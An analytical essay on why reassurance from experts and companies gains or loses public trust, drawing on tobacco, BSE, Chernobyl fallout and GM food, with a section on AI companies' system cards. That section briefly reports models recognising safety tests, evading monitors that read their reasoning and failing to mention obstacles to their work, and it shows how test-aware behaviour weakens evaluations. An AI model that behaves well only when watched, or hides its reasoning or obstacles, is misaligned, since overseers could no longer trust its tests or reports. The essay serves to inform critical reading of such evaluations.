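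These answers record what people think would sway them, whereas *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested what actually does. The researchers told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. They varied the study's partners, using every possible combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation. Participants rated how fairly the partners would conduct the research, from 1 to 7.

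Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 and the Union of Concerned Scientists alone scored 5.42. All eight combinations that included Kellogg's ranked below all seven that did not. On average, including the company lowered the rating by 0.92 points. In a second experiment, with 627 people, on the possible health benefits of genetically modified grain, including the company lowered the rating by 0.73 points. In both experiments, the partners had not yet produced any results, so participants were judging only motive.

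In a third experiment, participants explained their views in their own words. Of the 120 who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and one wrote that a food company's involvement brought to mind "the tobacco industry and all that corruption". Only 30% thought the other partners might keep Kellogg's in check.

Suspicion does not always change behaviour. Besley and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people thought less of research after learning that industry had paid for it, but patients were not much less likely to enrol in clinical trials when the researchers had financial conflicts of interest.

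### Disclosure and other safeguards

The usual remedy is to make experts declare their interests, so that listeners can allow for them. This works only if the declaration is detailed enough. In the 1990s tobacco companies paid for a study of smokers' spouses in Japan to cast doubt on earlier evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. The published article acknowledged financial support from several tobacco companies. Bero shows that it did not disclose that a law firm working for the industry had managed the project, that a tobacco company scientist had supervised it, or that the sole named author was an industry consultant. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later showed that the article excluded results that did not fit its conclusion.

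Even a full declaration of a conflict of interest can make expert advice worse. Besley and colleagues cite *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this effect. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

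In an invented example, an adviser who would have said that a $10 jar held $12 says $15 because the guesser has been warned. The guesser takes off $2 for bias and settles on $13, which is further from the true value than the $12 they would have accepted without the warning. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say and because they feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

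Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one. The coin-jar advisers had no such choice. This matters for AI because a professor can turn down a company's grant rather than declare it, but an employee of the company cannot turn down the salary without leaving the job.

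Safeguards stronger than disclosure also seem to restore little trust. Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, returned to the trans fat study and told 1,263 people about one of three safeguards, or none. A rule keeping funders at arm's length from the research raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points, an independent advisory board by 0.28 and open data by 0.17, though the open data effect was not statistically significant. Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by about a point or more. In a second experiment, with 1,076 people, adding a second or third safeguard had no measurable benefit over having one. The best-rated partnership between Kellogg's and the university scored 5.20, below the 5.51 for the worst-rated partnership between the university and the campaigners.

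This result is hard to reconcile with the Pew survey, in which most people said that open data would raise their trust. People may overestimate how much such measures affect their trust. The experiment may also have understated the effect, because everyone in the first test read that the partners were putting a procedure in place to protect the research, even those who were told of no particular safeguard. Safeguards may still do a lot to keep research honest even if they hardly change public opinion.

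### What people who speak about AI stand to gain

Most people who know enough about AI to speak about its risks have some stake in the subject. The table lists the main financial stakes and the statements each would tend to encourage.

| Speaker | Stake | Statements it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives and staff | Salaries, and shares whose value depends on the company's growth | That the company's own products are safe; perhaps also that AI is very powerful |
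| Companies selling shares to the public | The share price, and lawsuits from investors if the company hides a risk | Reassurance to customers; warnings in documents for investors |
| Academics with company grants | Research money and access to models | Mild criticism of the funder, or none |
| AI safety groups | Donations from philanthropists worried about AI | That the danger is serious and needs more work |
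| Critics who call the danger exaggerated | Book sales, speaking fees, or investments that regulation would hurt | That fears of catastrophe are overblown |

Some people have stakes on more than one side. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and in 2021 led a large investment in the AI company Anthropic. A critic could cite his role in the institute to dismiss a warning from him about AI, and his investment to dismiss a reassurance. Knowing that someone has such a stake is of little use without considering which way it might bias them on the particular claim.

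The same test applies to critics of the companies. A safety group whose donors fear AI might lose its funding if it concluded that the danger was small, so readers have reason to discount its general warnings somewhat, as they do a company's reassurances. An employee's shares may be worth far more than a campaigner's salary, but a modest salary can matter a great deal to the person who lives on it. Bero, who received research funding from the American Cancer Society, acknowledges that public health groups tend to present risks in ways that emphasise harm. Her case against the tobacco companies still holds up because it rests largely on the companies' own documents, which anyone can read.

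Bero also gives two reasons why most known cases of manipulated research involve industry. Companies can afford expensive campaigns, and lawsuits have forced some of them to open their files. Few campaign groups have had to open theirs, so the historical record probably makes them look somewhat better than they are. The public seems inclined to trust these groups. In the 2017 experiments, people saw a partnership as fairer when it included the Union of Concerned Scientists, but adding a university made no significant difference, even though the Union takes public positions and the university was there only to do research.

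### How far Americans trust AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned one of the largest surveys of American opinion about AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026), in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, reports how many trusted various institutions to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

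| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Asked to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety ahead of growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety.

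Respondents worried most about familiar harms, such as job loss (64%), becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* adds that AI "going rogue" came last of the twenty harms, at 27%. The roughly 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did, but 74% of them still wanted government involvement.

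The sample is large enough that the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, though this does not cover differences between people who join online panels and everyone else. The wording is a bigger limitation, because the survey asked whom respondents trusted to make decisions. Someone may not trust a company to decide how society uses AI but still believe its account of a safety test. The total also includes people who answered "don't know", so the 15% figure does not mean that the other 85% distrust AI companies.

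Independent experts came well ahead, but fewer than half of respondents trusted them. The survey did not name any experts or say who paid them, so the figure measures trust in the idea of an independent expert. Cigarette makers exploited that idea when they recruited university scientists. An AI company could gain credibility in the same way by hiring outside experts. Their independence would depend partly on who paid them, and the public would find it hard to judge.

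Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement. It was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, though their figure fell from 41% to 35%. Gallup asked about all kinds of businesses that use AI, so its 27% does not contradict Anthropic's 15%.

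People attribute both bad and good motives to AI companies. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults on why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks easier.

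### Whether publishing bad news earns belief

AI companies regularly publish unwelcome findings about themselves. A system card, a company's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and known faults, may describe the model deceiving its testers. Readers have good reason to believe such an admission because it goes against the company's interest.

Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020) found that people regard science advisory boards dominated by industry as legitimate only when the boards recommend stricter policies, which go against the industry's interest. If readers treat system cards the same way, they will believe the faults a company admits but won't give any more weight to its conclusion that the model is safe to release.

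Admitting a fault makes the rest of a company's report more believable only if the reader thinks the company would have admitted a worse one too. Suppose one company finds three faults in its model and publishes all three, while another finds eight and publishes the three mildest. Their reports look equally candid. Philip Morris's German laboratory also published real research, and readers had no way of knowing what the company's executives had held back.

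An act can also look like a greater sacrifice than it is. Tobacco companies ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, apparently against their own interest. Internal documents later showed that the real purpose was to fight regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among young people.

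Anthropic's survey is a milder example of a company paying for research and publishing an unwelcome finding, in this case that AI companies came last. But the low figure applies to the whole industry, so it does little to disadvantage Anthropic against its competitors. In the same announcement, Anthropic promotes its proposals for mandatory independent safety testing and for government power to block dangerous AI, which the survey's findings on regulation help to support. The figures are still believable, since YouGov did the fieldwork and Anthropic explains the method. However, they are little evidence of whether Anthropic would disclose a serious fault in one of its own models.

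A company could give better evidence by committing, before it runs its tests, to publish every result, and by letting an outsider compare the published report with the full record. Readers would then have some assurance about what the report left out. Judging by the trans fat experiments, the public might hardly notice these steps, but regulators, journalists and other researchers could still use the record to catch a company that broke its promise.

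## Reassurance that fails, and why trust is slow to return

Cigarette companies hid what they knew to keep selling cigarettes, but many of the British officials who reassured the public about "mad cow disease" seem to have believed the danger was small. Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Officials acknowledged the first British cases in November 1986, and ministers then spent most of a decade telling people that British beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease in humans, and that BSE had probably caused it.

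### What ministers knew about beef and what they told the public

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* uses the government's internal papers, which a public inquiry later obtained, to compare what officials wrote to each other with what ministers said in public. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to both promote the farming and food industries and protect consumers from unsafe food.

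Officials knew from the start that they could not rule out a danger to people. The ministry's scientists suspected that cattle had caught BSE from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie, a similar disease that had never been shown to harm humans. But experiments published in 1987 indicated that once a strain of scrapie jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which animals it would infect next. In early 1988 a senior official told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

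The ministry kept this to itself. Its laboratory scientists could not discuss the disease with outsiders, and officials at first decided not to make farmers report cases, partly because this "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". The government's Chief Medical Officer heard about BSE only in March 1988, 17 months after the ministry did. Meanwhile, farmers were selling most of their visibly sick cattle for food. In February 1988, officials proposed slaughtering these animals and compensating the owners. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that this would have cost about £1.5 million for the cases up to that summer. The minister, John MacGregor, refused. According to his private secretary, he wanted to know where the savings to pay for it would come from and thought the policy would make exports harder.

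At its first meeting, in June 1988, an expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood insisted on keeping sick cattle out of food. Its report, published the following year, judged the risk to humans remote. On 10 March 1989 the Agriculture Minister passed on this conclusion to Parliament, together with the committee's warning that the implications would be serious if it had judged wrongly (Hansard, 1989). On 4 April another MP asked about the hazard from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. A junior minister, Donald Thompson, answered in a single sentence, repeating that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health but leaving out the warning (Hansard, 1989).

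By 1990 ministers were claiming more than their advisers would support. In May of that year the government's new advisory committee on BSE told policy-makers that they could not justify saying categorically that there was no risk. The same month the Agriculture Minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. On 7 June he assured MPs that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe". The committee had drafted a paper on the safety of beef saying that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee. Officials removed that passage, and one assured ministers that the most inflammatory wording had gone.

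Ministers also didn't say how much contaminated material the safety rules allowed into food. In November 1989 the ministry banned brains, spinal cords and certain other cattle offal from human food. It chose these tissues because abattoirs could remove them easily and they were worth little. It still allowed lymph nodes and nerves, which were probably infectious, and liver, which was probably less infectious but fetched a good price. When ministers conceded that BSE might be dangerous, they said the ban kept all contaminated material out of the food supply, although their own scientists had told them it only reduced the amount.

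The advice was less purely scientific than ministers claimed. Southwood said in 1996 that his committee had considered a ban on all cattle brains "a no-goer", because the ministry already found the committee's proposals revolutionary. The public heard that the government was following its scientists, but had no way of knowing that the scientists had taken into account what the government would accept.

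### How the assurances blocked precautions

After ministers had called beef perfectly safe, any further precaution implied that it had not been. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone show that officials turned down cheap measures for this reason. At a ministry meeting in September 1989, officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from a carcass, which often included nerve tissue. They recognised that if they restricted it, they would find it hard to defend leaving other tissues alone. According to the minutes, "It was agreed not to raise it". A few months later, the environmental health officers who policed slaughterhouses asked for a rule that workers should cut the meat off a cow's head before opening the skull. Ministers were inclined to agree, but civil servants persuaded them that a new rule would fuel debate and lead to demands about spinal cords.

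The assurances also weakened the precautions already in force. The ministry had said that the offal ban was not scientifically necessary, so slaughterhouse staff had little reason to follow it carefully. One representative of the people enforcing the rules said they seemed like "a bit of window dressing". On unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found 48% of abattoirs breaking the rules.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the ministry could have introduced controls step by step without losing credibility if it had admitted that some risk remained and that removing all of it would cost too much. Slaughtering every animal that might have eaten contaminated feed would have meant killing nearly the whole British herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion. The argument is persuasive, but ministers' fears had some basis, since an honest statement in 1988 might well have led other countries to refuse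 British beef, as they did in 1996.

James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, report that British beef consumption fell by 40% after the March 1996 announcement. The fall, which writers on risk often cite as a collapse of trust in the government, equally shows that millions of people believed what the government had just told them. Having denied the danger for years, the ministry had strong reasons not to announce it, so people could take the warning seriously even if they now discounted everything else the ministry said. Beef sales had dropped once before, in 1990, when a cat caught a disease like BSE, but they recovered while ministers kept reassuring people, and flat reassurance worked for about five years.

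The Labour government set up the Phillips inquiry under a senior judge in January 1998, and the inquiry reported in October 2000 after hearing from more than 600 witnesses. It concluded that the government had followed an approach to public information "whose object was sedation". But it also found that ministers had been anxious to protect human health, that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers, and that most of the policies were right, though late and badly enforced. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cannot see how the evidence fits the inquiry's conclusions about the government's motives.

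MacGregor's refusal in 1988 supports van Zwanenberg and Millstone, since his recorded reasons were money and exports. The later behaviour fits Phillips better. Officials who sincerely think a danger is remote may see the public's alarm as the bigger threat and start to manage it. They would then have given their honest best guess while misleading the public about how uncertain it was. Outsiders could hardly have told which motive officials had, and the effect on the food supply was the same. The government later moved food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency.

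The new form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain. When van Zwanenberg and Millstone wrote, scientists thought there might be anywhere from a hundred to a million more cases. So the officials who expected a small effect were closer to the truth than many people feared in 1996. But they had no grounds for saying beef was perfectly safe, because nobody in 1990 could have known how many people would fall ill.

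### Why bad news outweighs good news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, tested the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and read 45 short news items about it, some designed to raise trust in its managers and others to lower it. The students rated the effect each item would have on their trust, from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). Half (50.0%) gave a 6 or 7 to bad news about the health of people living nearby, but only 18.3% did so for the matching good news. The good news with by far the most effect was about a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down. Unlike most of the other good news, which only reassured residents, the board would have let them act on their doubts.

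Slovic gives four reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day while safe operation has no obvious beginning or end. Bad events also carry more weight once noticed. People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust perpetuates itself. Someone who distrusts a plant's managers avoids them, missing experiences that might change their mind, and interprets whatever the managers do through that distrust.

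The ratings support the claim that bad news affects trust more than good news, but they don't establish how trust changes over time, because students were predicting their own reactions to invented events, one at a time. The good and bad events may also not have been equally surprising. People expect a nuclear plant not to make its neighbours ill, so they learn little from a report that it hasn't.

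The students may also have reacted as they did because they already disliked nuclear power. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys on news about the nuclear and food industries. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it, but people who already distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after either kind of news. In the nuclear survey, they also saw good news as less positive than others did and found bad news more informative than good news.

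Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food to test two explanations for why bad news affects trust more than good news. If bad news is more informative, it should outweigh good news for everyone. If people interpret events to fit their opinions, supporters should give more weight to good news. People with clear opinions mostly fit the second explanation, but bad news still had the greater effect on those with middling attitudes. The asymmetry principle therefore seems to hold best for undecided people, and much of the asymmetry in a hostile population comes from its existing hostility.

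Trust can recover quickly, and the best example comes from the same country and period. James and Marks used the Eurobarometer, a regular European opinion survey, to track British trust in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. Between 1998 and 2000, the British media carried a run of alarming stories, including a scientist's televised claim that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats and the discovery that farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified rapeseed. The share of people who trusted at least one of the three groups to tell the truth about biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% by 2002.

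This is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of Slovic's principle, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents counted as trusting even if they had confidence only in universities, and the survey questioned different people each time. The word "biotechnology" may also have made some respondents think of medicine. James and Marks explain the rebound partly by scientific knowledge, since people who answered more questions about genetics correctly were more trusting. But in their main analysis, knowledge, perceived risks and benefits, and the other factors together accounted for only 7–10% of the variation that best separated trusting people from the rest. A simpler explanation is that none of the feared harms from modified food materialised. Trust in the ministry's assurances about beef had no such chance to recover, because people had died.

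### What years without a disaster prove

It is partly rational for trust to fall faster than it recovers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident thinks a nuclear plant is equally likely to be well run, with a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, or badly run, with a 10% chance. A year without an accident lowers the probability that it is badly run only from 50% to 47%. An accident raises it to 99%, because accidents are a hundred times more likely at a badly run plant. It would then take about 44 years without an accident for the probability to return to 50%. Replacing the managers could shorten this, since the accident would be weaker evidence about the people now in charge.

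The same arithmetic gives a limit on what a clean record can show. If the chance of a disaster each year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest annual risk that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only one time in twenty:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a disaster | Highest annual risk consistent with the record |
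|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A three-year record can't rule out an annual risk of 63%, although it isn't evidence that the risk is anywhere near that high. Anyone who believes the risk is much lower needs another reason, such as an understanding of how the technology works. Records from many plants can be combined into thousands of years of operation, but only if the plants are similar and don't share a hidden fault.

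Southwood's committee relied on the fact that scrapie had been in British sheep for more than two hundred years without any evidence that people had caught it. That record was much weaker evidence about BSE, which might have been a different disease. When cats began to fall ill in 1990, this suggested that BSE was different, since cats do not catch scrapie. CJD also takes years to appear, so nobody would have noticed any harm between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, when, by one estimate, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were each at least halfway through the incubation period.

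AI companies have an even shorter record. ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot widely used by the general public, appeared in November 2022, and four years without a catastrophe are consistent with an annual risk of up to 53%. Companies also replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so much of this record comes from systems that hardly anyone still uses. The record is much better evidence about common harms. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one of every ten thousand conversations, ordinary use would produce cases within hours, though somebody would have to notice and report them.

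### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts could say how uncertain they are instead of offering flat reassurance, but officials often fear that this will make them look incompetent. Earlier research gave them some reason to worry. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports studies in which giving a range made the source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

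In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty lowers trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

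| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers, while the verbal caveat lowered both. In a second experiment, the caveat again lowered trust in the number, but not in the writers. Doubling the width of the range had little effect, perhaps because readers had no way to tell whether a range was wide.

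Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when more was at stake. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower both. In a further experiment with 2,309 people in Britain, adding ranges to forecasts of future deaths did equally little damage to trust.

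Admitting bad news is harder than admitting a margin of error. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Describing the drawbacks openly made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take it. Lower acceptance is not a failure when the drawbacks are real, but an authority that wants people to accept a product this month still has a reason to avoid candour, even if candour would serve it better later.

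These experiments measured trust within minutes. None followed people until an estimate turned out to be wrong, when having admitted uncertainty should help most. They also used quantities that statisticians can give a range for. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a company that wants to be honest about that risk may be able to offer only the kind of verbal caveat that lowered trust.

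### Reassurance from AI companies

A typical system card describes tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and concludes that the model falls below a threshold the company has set or that its safeguards are good enough for release. System cards seldom call a model "perfectly safe". Some claims are comparative. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that its new models scored about the same as an earlier one on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and did worse on two tests of whether they mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Readers can learn from this whether the new models are worse than the old one, but not whether the old one was safe enough.

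The conclusions of a system card depend on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of such awareness than the earlier model and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

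Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers a 10% chance of danger to 2.3%. If the dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, it passes 60% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 6.6%. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much if the model recognises them all by the same clues. By publishing signs that their models recognise tests, the companies are doing what the Agriculture Ministry would not, and giving readers a reason to discount the companies' own conclusions. But readers will miss the warning if a spokesman or a newspaper reports only that the model passed, as Thompson reported Southwood's conclusion without its warning.

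Companies also reassure people about what they will do in future. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so publicly, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly welcomed the update but accused the company of quietly dropping a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

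In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy instead committed Anthropic to disclosing more about risks. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

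The BSE case partly supports both sides. The ministry did harm by defending its position after the evidence had changed, so a company should be free to revise its rules. But Anthropic's stated reason was mainly its competitors' conduct, which is not evidence that the original safeguard was unnecessary. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, so if a company withdraws one at that point, readers can reasonably trust its remaining promises less.

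Several US states are suing OpenAI over what they allege was false reassurance. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

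No court has ruled on these allegations. They concern harms that ordinary use can reveal, so OpenAI's records may show how often the harms occurred and what its staff knew when the company described the product as safe. Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest that the lawsuits will influence people who are undecided about AI the most, whatever the courts find. OpenAI's reply compares its protections with those of its competitors, but even the best protections in the industry could still protect children poorly.

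## What happens when experts dismiss the concerns of ordinary people

While Britain's Ministry of Agriculture was telling the public that beef was safe, it was also advising sheep farmers whose hills were contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Its scientists seem to have believed what they told the farmers, but they lost the farmers' trust because their predictions failed, they didn't admit it, and they largely ignored what the farmers knew about their own land.

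### Sheep farming in Cumbria after Chernobyl

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto upland Britain. Scientists and politicians at first called the effects negligible. On 13 May the ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb in Cumbria, in north-west England, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

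The reasoning behind the three weeks appears in Nisbet (2026), *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. After 21 days on clean grass, a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would have

1,500 × ½^(21/12) ≈ 450 becquerels per kilogram,

which is well under the limit. The scientists expected the new grass to be clean because they thought the soil would trap the caesium. Lowland clay soils do trap it, and the research came from those. But the hills have acid, peaty soils in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up through its roots and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. About 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom came under restriction, and the last restrictions ended only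 in June 2012.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne reports long interviews with the Cumbrian hill farmers. Officials had advised them to keep their lambs on cleaner valley pasture until caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and the farmers knew that the extra lambs would strip it and harm the next year's breeding. One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

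Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the sheep. They spread the bentonite on fenced plots and put sheep inside. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

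These failures made farmers doubt the scientists on another question, the source of the caesium. A 1957 reactor fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex had contaminated much of the same area, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. Scientists now insisted that the fallout carried Chernobyl's "fingerprint", a distinctive ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout but about ten to one in old Sellafield material, because caesium-134 decays much faster. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the hilltops before 1986, the ministry sent them figures that included none. It later emerged that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

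The farmers were right about grass and sheep because they had worked with both all their lives. They had no such experience with isotopes, so they judged the claim by the record of the scientists making it. That record gave them good reason to doubt the scientists' certainty, but it didn't show where the caesium came from, and the farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were wrong too.

Wynne's interviews cannot show how common each view was. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of the book that includes his study, calls its findings "hardly surprising". The farmers never came to trust the central ministry. But according to Nisbet, scientists from a local research institute stayed on the farms, talked openly about what they didn't know, and earned a reputation for plain speaking. They had the advantage of being neighbours, and Nisbet is not a detached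 observer, because she worked on later consultations with the farmers. Still, admitting uncertainty does not seem to have harmed the local scientists.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. If this assumption is right, the remedy is to teach people more science. Wynne finds it behind much of the British interest in "public understanding of science" that followed a 1985 Royal Society report.

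The farmers' case counts against the model, since the scientists also lacked important knowledge. A broader test is whether people who know more science agree more with the experts. In 1999 the Eurobarometer survey asked Europeans whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, while genetically modified ones do. Of the respondents, 35% correctly said it was false, 35% said it was true and 30% did not know.

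In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) studied how officials, companies and campaigners talked about the public. They often heard that 70% of people believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes. The survey's actual figure was half that, and only 65% even if everyone who admitted not knowing is included. The study also cites analyses of the same surveys that found no linear relation between knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food, and some evidence that learning more makes people more sceptical or more divided.

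Knowledge does have some influence on trust. In James and Marks's British data, people who answered more questions about genetics correctly were somewhat more trusting, and in Pew's survey on research funding, people who knew more science were more suspicious of industry money. So extra knowledge may reassure people about a technique while making them warier of the company that sells it. Slovic concludes that scientific literacy is important but not central to disputes about risk.

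Experts who accept the deficit model often respond to worried people by comparing risks, saying for example that driving to work is more dangerous than eating genetically modified food. Slovic's research suggests that most people already know such facts. Laypeople who are asked specifically about deaths rank hazards in much the same order as experts do. People who still object after hearing the comparison are probably objecting to something other than the death rate.

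### Genetically modified food and the questions people asked

Marris and colleagues ran 55 group discussions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000 to find out what people were objecting to. Participants acknowledged that they knew little about genetics. They asked why anyone needed genetically modified crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told the public before the food reached the shops. They also wanted to know who would be responsible for unforeseen harm and what plans existed for dealing with it.

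Scientists and companies mostly replied that genetically modified food was safe to eat. This answered one of the participants' questions, and nothing since has shown that the answer was wrong. But toxicology tests can't determine who profits from a modified tomato or who would pay if a modified crop spread.

Participants also reasoned about safety from things they did know. They knew that bees fly from field to field, so they expected pollen to travel. They knew that people at work cut corners, so they expected rules that looked sound on paper to fail in places. Above all, they drew on how institutions had behaved before. They saw the BSE affair as typical of how such institutions act, whereas officials tended to blame it for a sudden collapse of trust. Participants took it for granted that science could not foresee everything and didn't demand zero risk, but they distrusted institutions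 that denied this uncertainty.

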